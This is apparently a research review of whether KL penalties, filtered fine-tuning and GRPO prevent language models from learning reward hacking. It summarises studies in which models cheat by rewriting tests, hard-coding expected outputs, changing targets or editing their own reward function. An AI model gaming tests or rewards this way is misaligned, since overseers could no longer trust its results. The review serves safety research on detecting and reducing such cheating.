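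They also used the chemistry questions to separate the effect of the update rule from that of the source of the samples. Fine-tuning on correct answers freshly sampled from the model, with no penalty for wrong ones, behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, a DPO-like loss trained on other models' answers, was closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. So the advantage came from fresh samples, and filtered fine-tuning can have it too.

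In *RL's Razor*, the supervised answers in mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those in chemistry from GPT-4o, both much stronger models with their own ways of writing. Filtered fine-tuning and RWR usually train a model on its own outputs, so the paper is weak evidence that these methods move a model further from the base model than a policy gradient does.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them for two passes. They compared this with training on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and with GRPO. Each cell below gives the forward KL, then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

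| Model and new task | Own filtered answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |

Training the model on its own filtered answers moved it as much as 20 times as far from the base model as GRPO did. Part of this gap comes from measuring the forward KL, which becomes infinite after even one perfect round of filtering. The GRPO runs in the table also had a KL penalty and the supervised runs didn't, though removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most cases.

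Training on stale samples was probably a larger cause of the forgetting. When Chen and colleagues drew new answers from the latest model at the start of each pass, supervised training matched the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers and caused little or no forgetting. They didn't need to sample new answers at every step, as GRPO does.

KL predicted forgetting less well here than in *RL's Razor*. The correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. The Qwen model lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 on one task but only 3 points at a KL of 25.0 on another.

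KL wouldn't be a good measure of hacking even if it correlated perfectly with forgetting. Forgetting is a loss of skill on tasks outside the training, while hacking is a way of scoring well on the training task. A model that learns to cheat on programming exercises might still answer history questions as well as before.

### The nearest way to pass may be to cheat

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, an idealised policy gradient converges on the model closest to the base model, in reverse KL, that always passes the test. Neural networks meet the conditions of the proof only approximately. Even if they met them exactly, the closest model that always passes could be one that exploits a loophole in the test.

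Staying close to the base model helps avoid reward hacking only if the base model usually passes by honest means. If the base model solves a problem honestly 1% of the time and uses a loophole 10% of the time, a model that always uses the loophole is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from the base model, while one that always solves the problem honestly is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, away. The closest model that always passes is 2.2 nats away and keeps the base model's ten-to-one ratio of loophole to honest solutions, so it cheats 91% of the time.

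The direction of the KL matters even more for hacking than for forgetting. When a rare behaviour becomes common, the forward KL is smaller than the reverse KL. A developer who used the forward KL, the forgetting measure from *RL's Razor*, as a warning sign for hacking would therefore be using the less sensitive measure.

A small enough KL does limit how much more common cheating can become. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behaviour can rise by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but it reaches 100 points at 2 nats and so rules out nothing. In the earlier experiments with DPO and its relative HyPO, the models ended between 27 and 69 nats from where they started, much too far for the limit to apply in any useful way.

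The average KL from the base model can be small even when the trained model always uses an exploit on some prompts. If the one-in-a-million exploit becomes certain on 1% of prompts and nothing changes elsewhere, the KL is 13.8 nats on each of those prompts but only 0.14 nats on average.

### A large reward at almost no distance

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider how much reward a model can gain from each instance of cheating, rather than how often it cheats. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask what happens if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

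Suppose, for example, that the error exceeds any value $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^2$. It then exceeds 100 in one output out of ten thousand, and 1,000 in one out of a million. We can now build a model in two steps.

1. Copy the base model, except that outputs with an error above $t$ appear a fraction $5/t$ of the time. Their odds of appearing have risen enormously, but they are still rare when $t$ is large.
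2. Work out the effect on the average score. With this distribution, errors above $t$ average $2t$, so these outputs contribute $\frac{5}{t}\times 2t = 10$ to the average, whatever $t$ is.

The KL divergence from the base model is approximately

$$\frac{5}{t}\big(\ln(5t) - 1\big)$$

which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The last column of the table gives the largest gain the same KL could buy if the reward followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

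| $t$ | Share of outputs with errors above $t$ | KL from base (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.26 | 9.9 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.038 | 10.0 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.0049 | 10.0 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the model behaves exactly like the base model 99.95% of the time. Its average proxy reward is 10 higher, but a user would notice no improvement. Replacing the 5 with 50 would raise the gain to about 100, and the KL would still approach zero as $t$ grows. The proxy reward minus any fixed multiple of the KL therefore has no upper limit, so a stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem.

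Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove that such models exist, but not that training would find them. They think it more likely that under an ordinary KL penalty the reward and the KL would both keep growing, possibly along with true quality. They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed value. Once a model reaches that value, it can still gain reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, which may lower its true quality.

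Filtering has the same weakness, since two filtered models can be equally far from the base model even if one has improved greatly and the other hardly at all. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a developer keeps the top one output in 10,000 by proxy reward. The reverse KL is 9.2 nats whatever the distribution of the proxy's errors. If the errors are normal, independent of quality and have the same standard deviation, the outputs that pass have an average quality of 2.8. With the heavy-tailed errors above, the average is about 0.02, since nearly all of the outputs passed because of an enormous error.

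Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is instead light-tailed under the base model, a limited KL allows only a limited gain in reward, and the gain vanishes as the KL goes to zero. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the quality of the best penalised model grow without bound. A reward with a maximum score, such as a pass-or-fail test, is always light-tailed.

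That is a valid reply to the heavy-tail argument, but a bounded score prevents disaster only close to the base model and guarantees little a few nats away. The one-in-a-million exploit from earlier in the report had a score of only 10, and exponential tilting still turned half of the outputs into exploits at about 7 nats. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an exploit is an output whose large error goes with low quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption seems to fail in practice.

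Tests of two open reward models mostly found no heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. For random strings of tokens, the results were less clear for one of the two reward models. The tests also included a search for strings with unusually high scores. A model that output the best string from this search 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore don't seem to offer what the argument needs, which is enormous rewards at a small distance from the base model. A reward with no natural ceiling, such as the profit from an automated business, might offer them.

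### What penalties did in recent language-model tests

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that had a deliberate loophole. The grader gave full marks if the program passed the real tests or if the model wrote its own test function, even an empty one, that ran without an error. Before every problem, they gave the model a system prompt saying it was an expert programmer. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it used the loophole and its solution was wrong.

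| Training | Problems solved | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The second row shows hacking without forgetting. The model solved more problems than before, and it cheated on 91% of those it got wrong. It cheated just as often when the prompt included an instruction not to.

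The ordinary penalty stopped the reward hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model under all four prompts that Zhao and colleagues tested. They conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. The evidence on hacking is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Accuracy after plain GRPO had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across the three runs, and under the default prompt, which has no system message, it was no higher than before training. The paper also reports results for only one strength of the ordinary penalty, so a weaker one might have kept more of the accuracy gain.

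It isn't obvious why the penalty prevented cheating so completely. Its weight was 0.05, and passing the grader was worth 3 points. Even 13.8 nats would subtract only about 0.7 points, so cheating should still have earned a higher total reward. This calculation is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but the rescaling would have to be very large to change the conclusion. More likely, the penalty kept the model from finding the loophole often enough to learn it within 200 updates. If so, the model might have learned to cheat with longer training.

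The last row of the table shows that it matters which prompts are used to measure the distance. Zhao and colleagues trained the model under the programmer prompt but applied the penalty only to its responses under the default prompt. The penalty did not directly limit how far the model could move on its training prompts, yet the model still hardly cheated. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged the exploit in every context, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to sample and reward it. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the prompts in the table even with a penalty one-fifth as strong, while stronger penalties mainly reduced accuracy.

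In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) did not use distance from the base model at all. They reasoned that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a particular arrangement of brackets might fool a judge, while a slight variation does not. Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the reward, which steers training towards broad, flat peaks. To estimate the extra term, it moves the parameters slightly along the gradient and computes the gradient again.

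They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two rewards. One automatically checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with scores from a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on new problems for Qwen 2.5 models of two sizes.

| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
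|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Automatic check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the judge was easy to fool, the KL penalty prevented a near-total collapse in the larger model. With the more reliable automatic check, the penalty made no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. This suggests that the benefit of a KL penalty depends mainly on how bad the reward is.

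The gradient penalty did better in all four cases without limiting the distance from the base model. During an unpenalised run with the judge, the length of the gradient also rose when the hacking began, so it could serve as a warning sign. But Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward can have broad peaks that are wrong, which their method might favour. A judge that always prefers longer answers could produce such a peak. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete.

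The same paper provides evidence that the gold reward can depend on the path a model takes away from the base model, as well as on how far it goes. If training always followed a single path, resetting the reference model would amount to weakening the KL penalty. On summaries of Reddit posts, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters won 78.1% of comparisons when trained using GRPO with resets, as judged by a gold reward model. It won 62.2% with a carefully tuned fixed penalty, and no weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. Three of the four models tested improved with resets, and the fourth did about equally well either way.

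### How far can the data support a model?

If a developer does limit the KL, the right limit should depend on how much the reward model knows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a rule for this. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between responses, a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt, and the trained model may move $K$ nats from the base model. The gain in gold reward is then at most

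$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms come from separate limits. Moving $K$ nats from the base model can raise a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, as in the earlier example of tilting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, so the data can at most identify the best relevant one. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving further can't raise the limit on the gold reward, but it can still exploit errors in the reward model.

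With $p$ at 1%, 100,000 comparisons support a KL budget of about 7.6 nats, and a million support about 9.9. Ten times as much data therefore adds only 2.3 nats and raises the largest possible gain from 3.9 standard deviations to 4.5. A developer who doubled the KL budget after doubling the data would far exceed the budget the data can support.

The experiments support slow growth in peak gold reward more clearly than they support the exact formula. With between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest reward model, and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted far worse, at 57.1%. The tests used best-of-n and exponential tilting. PPO needs far more KL for the same improvement, so a budget of 7.6 nats might stop it long before it had made the improvements available from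 the reward model.

The formula also doesn't account for exploits that are missing from the comparisons. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simple setup where a judge wrongly rewards a set of rare bad outputs. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, which together make up one in a thousand of the base model's outputs. The judge scores each at 1 when its true value is −1, and correctly scores good outputs at 0. The judge's mean squared error on base-model outputs is only 0.004, but tilting with $\tau = 0.1$ produces a model that gives bad outputs 96% of the time. This model is 6.4 nats from the base model, which is within the budget that 100,000 comparisons would seem to support.

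Labelling more base-model outputs corrects this very slowly. After 71,000 labels, about half of the bad outputs would still be missing from the sample. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead label outputs sampled from the model that the flawed judge would produce, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. In this example, about 1,540 such labels would find all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability. The calculation assumes that a label corrects only the output it belongs to, so it understates how well base-model samples work, since a real judge would generalise from one bad output to similar ones. But in their experiments with clinical notes and with flattery of users, correcting the judge with base-model samples still left the hacking in place, while correcting it with the chosen samples reduced the hacking.

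### When is a comparison at equal KL fair?

Comparing methods at equal KL is fair when drift itself is the concern. A developer who needs a model to keep its old skills may reasonably ask which method gains the most gold reward at a given KL, although the evidence on forgetting suggests that KL is an imperfect measure of lost skills. The comparison is also fair when the methods differ in only one respect. Tang and colleagues' online and offline training came close to this, though drift that did not raise reward could still explain part of the gap they found.

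Comparing methods by KL is much less fair when they use KL differently. Suppose one method makes a model slightly more formal, changing each word's probabilities by an average of 0.05 nats, which adds up to 25 nats over a 500-word answer. Another method teaches a model to always use an exploit that the base model used once in a thousand answers, which takes 6.9 nats. By KL, the more formal model has moved more than three times as far from the base model as the one that always uses the exploit. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed a similar difference between best-of-n and PPO.

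Supervised training on another model's answers is a more extreme case, because it can move a model a long way without using a reward. Sometimes methods can't be compared at the same distance. In the *Retaining by Doing* experiment on following instructions, the Llama model's KL was 2.6 after GRPO and 52.4 after training on its own filtered answers. Those two figures don't show what either method would have done at the other's distance.

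Researchers also have to calculate the KL the same way for every method, using the same direction, the same prompts, and totals for whole answers instead of averages per word if the answers differ in length. The χ² divergence behind χPO would be a useful second measure, though its sensitivity to rare outputs also makes it hard to estimate from samples.

The most informative comparison would be between models that have gained the same proxy reward and have the same KL from the base model. A difference in their gold rewards would be better evidence that one exploited the proxy reward more than the other, compared with matching on KL alone. The penalised and unpenalised runs in Flow-GRPO had similar task scores but different distances from the base model, and most of the language-model comparisons matched neither proxy reward nor distance.

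## Does filtering out bad samples stop a model learning to cheat?

Filtering stops a model from learning to cheat only if the filter can tell cheating from honest success. The usual filter can't, because it selects samples only by their score. When researchers removed every known hack from one training set, cheating stayed near zero even during later reinforcement learning. But in another experiment, a model trained only on honest solutions cheated more often afterwards, probably because it also learned from the reasoning that came with them. Training with policy gradients may never turn up a rare exploit, but if it does, the exploit can become common within about a hundred steps.

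The experiments in this section use tasks where researchers can count cheating directly, instead of inferring it from a second reward model.

### Filtering by a score the model can cheat

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of questions with scoring that rewarded bad answers. In some sets, for example, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief earned full marks. They used expert iteration, and in each round they kept the highest-scoring of the model's five answers to each of 400 prompts.

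After 15 rounds, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on four kinds of task it had not trained on. The increase was 19 percentage points on a task where the model chose between a correct program and one that hard-coded the expected test results, one of which was wrong. It was only 1 point on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about its own conduct.

The model reasoned in a scratchpad that the scorer never saw, and during training it began to reason more often about how its answers would be evaluated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the hacking spread through this reasoning because it is useful on many tasks. Every prompt in their experiment could be hacked, which is far from normal, and they did not test any policy gradient methods.

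Filtering can also concentrate rare hacks. Suppose a model hacks the test in 1% of its attempts at every problem, but some problems are much harder to solve honestly than others.

| Honest solutions | Hacks | Hacks as a share of samples that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0% | 1% | 100% |

If a developer keeps one passing answer per problem, most of the answers kept for the hardest problems will be hacks. Keeping every passing answer makes hacks a smaller share of the data, because it adds more honest answers to easy problems.

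Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured how many hacks get through an ordinary filter. In their task, a model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test always pass.

The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks. The model sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a real solution, which is consistent with the table.

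Khalifa and colleagues then trained smaller open models on the filtered solutions. These models still almost never hacked, as one would expect from copying data that is almost 99% honest. Hacking became a problem when they continued training with GRPO.

### How GRPO spreads an exploit

Several of these models learned to exploit the test within 100 steps of GRPO. The worst, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token. The same model had not learned to hack when GRPO started from its original version, so the difference came from the few hacks in the filtered data. But Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

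The share of hacks in the data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the two models whose hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions (about 1.2%). In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained it on only 100 hacks among 2,000 solutions (5%), and its hacking rate after GRPO reached about 80%. The two experiments also differed in the amount of honest data. But within the second experiment, which kept the dataset size fixed, raising the share of hacks from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking start earlier in all three models tested.

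The filtered data also affected which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through GRPO alone, always changed the problem instead, usually by replacing the target with a number it could reach.

Hacking also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among the 7B model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an AI monitor judged to be cheating rose from 3% before any training to 38% after GRPO. The model cheated in a new way, by copying expected answers from the visible tests into its code.

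GRPO's scaling of rewards helps explain the speed. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives each answer a coefficient of almost exactly

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sqrt{\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and $\bar r$ is the average for the group. If one answer in eight passes, its coefficient is 2.65. If four pass, each gets 1. A lone hack on a problem the model can't solve therefore gets more than twice the push of an honest answer to a problem it solves half the time. Filtered fine-tuning that keeps every passing answer gives the hack and the honest answer equal weight.

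The same paper contains the experiment described earlier, in which GRPO trained a model to satisfy a flawed checker while its correct answers almost disappeared. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table, but the checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt contained a "hint" that had the correct last pair but at least one error before it, so copying the hint was a hack. Supervised training had already taught the model to copy the hint, and 39.1% of its responses were hacks before GRPO began. The experiment therefore shows how GRPO amplifies an exploit the model has already learned, but not how it finds a new one.

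The paper also works out when an exact policy gradient shifts the balance from correct answers to hacks. Let $p$ be the share of responses the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the changes to the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers respectively. The log-odds of a hack against a correct answer then change at the rate

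$$p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\Big]$$

The last term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because common hacks contribute more to each update. The other term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes the model favour hacks over correct answers. If that learning makes the model favour correct answers instead, the term is negative and can be large enough to stop the model from shifting towards hacks.

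In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout training when hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Removing only some of the hacks before reinforcement learning could therefore still help. But 10% isn't a safe level in general, since 1.2% was enough to cause widespread hacking in Countdown-Code. Hacks may have made up a much larger share of the responses to problems where honest solutions were rare.

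### When training never finds the exploit

Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with GRPO alone never learned to cheat and got better at the arithmetic instead. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, also reports difficulty getting models to learn to hack. EleutherAI's researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and included hints from which a model could work out how to cheat. They tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, even the slow rise in hacking was overstated, because some of the programs counted as hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

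A single loophole that works on every problem is much easier to learn. In one such experiment, Qwen3-4B could pass any programming problem by replacing the function that tested its code. It tried this in only 0.09% of its answers before training. With 256 answers per step, that would be about one attempt every four steps at the start of GRPO training. Hacking took over after 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained model hacked 79% of the time. The loophole in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also worked on every problem.

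In EleutherAI's tests, by contrast, each checker was vulnerable to a different kind of exploit, so discovering one didn't help much with the others unless the model generalised. To test whether models would generalise, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then gave the models problems with 13 other kinds. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. The training had taught both models how to cheat, but only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to do it unprompted. It used the new exploits about 25% of the time when not asked to cheat, while Qwen did so less than 5% of the time.

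Filtered fine-tuning can also stall because the model produces too few exploits to train on. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o-mini by expert iteration on a series of increasingly serious hacks, from flattery to falsifying a checklist. They used a final task, in which the model could edit its own reward function, only for testing. With ordinary sampling, two of three training runs stopped early because the model produced fewer than ten successful hacks for the next stage.

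They then changed only how the model produced its samples. It could attempt a task up to five times, seeing its score and reflecting on it after each failure. Two of the three runs produced a model that edited its reward function, although very rarely. No model trained on ordinary samples did so. The update rule and the budget for generated text were the same, so the extra hacking came from better exploration. McKee-Reid and colleagues warn that their experiment was small. The tasks also rewarded nothing but hacking, so every sample that passed the filter was a hack.

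GRPO can have the same limitation. In Chaudhry's puzzle experiment, the base model solved 98.0% of 100 problems when given 64 attempts at each, while the GRPO models solved 95.7–96.7%. GRPO had made the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, without adding new abilities. If exploits work the same way, a developer could learn a lot about the risk of reward hacking by sampling the base model many times before training.

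Chaudhry compared filtering and GRPO on the same problems, but used an exact checker that made this kind of cheating impossible. None of the studies here trained both kinds of model on the same exploitable task, so it is unclear whether policy gradients find more exploits because of their update rule or because they usually draw more fresh samples.

### Removing every hack

Khalifa and colleagues also removed all the hacks from the filtered solutions before supervised training. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same GRPO setup, and hacking stayed near zero throughout. The model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any approach they tried.

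This is good evidence that clean data can avoid teaching a model an exploit, but weaker evidence that it keeps the model from finding one, because this model hadn't learned to hack under GRPO. A harder test would use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which found an exploit without help.

Removing every hack can also fail, at least under unusual conditions. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one wrong test each and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one. It wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The researchers then kept only the solutions that a language model judged honest, and checked many of these by hand. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instruction that had encouraged it to cheat.

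After training, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. The likely cause is the reasoning before each solution in the training samples. This reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the samples, stated an intention to pass them in about a third, and identified a wrong test in a fifth. Training on such samples teaches a model to think about passing the tests without being asked, which could sometimes lead it to cheat.

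There are several objections to this explanation:

- The change of prompt may matter more than the reasoning. Training a model to behave without an instruction as it did with one is a known technique, so it would be natural for some of the instruction's influence to remain. When the researchers kept the original prompt during training, hacking fell.
- Filtering may have changed the mix of problems. If it removed the problems where cheating was easiest, the rest could have contained a lot of talk about cheating with little opportunity to do it. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing from ten answers to each problem.
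- Nobody trained a model on the solutions alone, without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

The effect also depended on how often the model cheated before training. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. In every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

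The result with the original prompt is reassuring, and it is the more relevant one for ordinary filtered fine-tuning. But developers sometimes generate data with one prompt and train with another, and a filter that checks only the final answer could then miss an important part of what the model learns.

Filtering the reasoning as well might help, but it wouldn't catch everything. In later work, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass" when it used new kinds of exploit. Early in training, the reasoning for 35 of 56 successful exploits had no such words, and these exploits looked accidental. Later in training, only 32 of 192 lacked them. This was supervised training, so the pattern could differ under reinforcement learning. But if early hacks are mostly accidents there too, a filter for suspicious reasoning would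 miss many of the samples that first teach a model to cheat.

Even honest training data can increase hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on answers from a model told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and in most settings it hacked more than it had before fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's safeguards, or that the model got better at understanding the questions. Fine-tuning on deliberate hacks raised the rate further, to between 1.3 and 2 times that of the better baseline (the original model or the one trained on honest answers).

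### Removing hacks or penalising them

During reinforcement learning, a developer who detects a hack can either leave it out of the update or give it a lower reward. The researchers who gave Qwen3-4B the single loophole tried both, with a perfect detector. Penalising hacks kept the final hacking rate at about 0%. Leaving them out let it rise to 0.9%, because correct answers that also tried to replace the test function stayed in the training data, and the model made such attempts increasingly often.

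Penalizing flagged samples and filtering them out differed little with a perfect detector. With less accurate detectors, penalties prevented more hacking than filtering, but they also did more harm to the model's programming ability. When the detector wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty makes the model less likely to produce it, while a filter only leaves it out of training.

A penalty can reduce hacking even if hacks still earn some reward. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and each version brought hacking below 20%. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four honest solutions worth 1 and four hacks worth 0.75. The average is 0.875, so the hacks score below average and GRPO makes them less likely. If the four honest solutions were failures instead, the hacks would score above average and become more likely. A small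 penalty therefore works only if the model can solve some of the problems honestly.

All of these methods need information that the original reward doesn't contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this by considering a checker that accepts two answers, one correct and one a hack. Swapping which answer is correct would not change the rewards, updates or training logs, so no filter, penalty or monitor that uses only those records can identify the hack.

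Checking a fraction of accepted responses can work nearly as well as checking all of them. In the digit-replacement task, the researchers checked a random quarter of accepted responses for correctness, an average of 72 per run. They used the results to make hacks less likely during GRPO, while adjusting each update to avoid lowering the overall acceptance rate. The final model gave correct answers 95.2% of the time and hacks 4.4% of the time. Checking every accepted response took about 293 checks and raised correctness to 97.2%.
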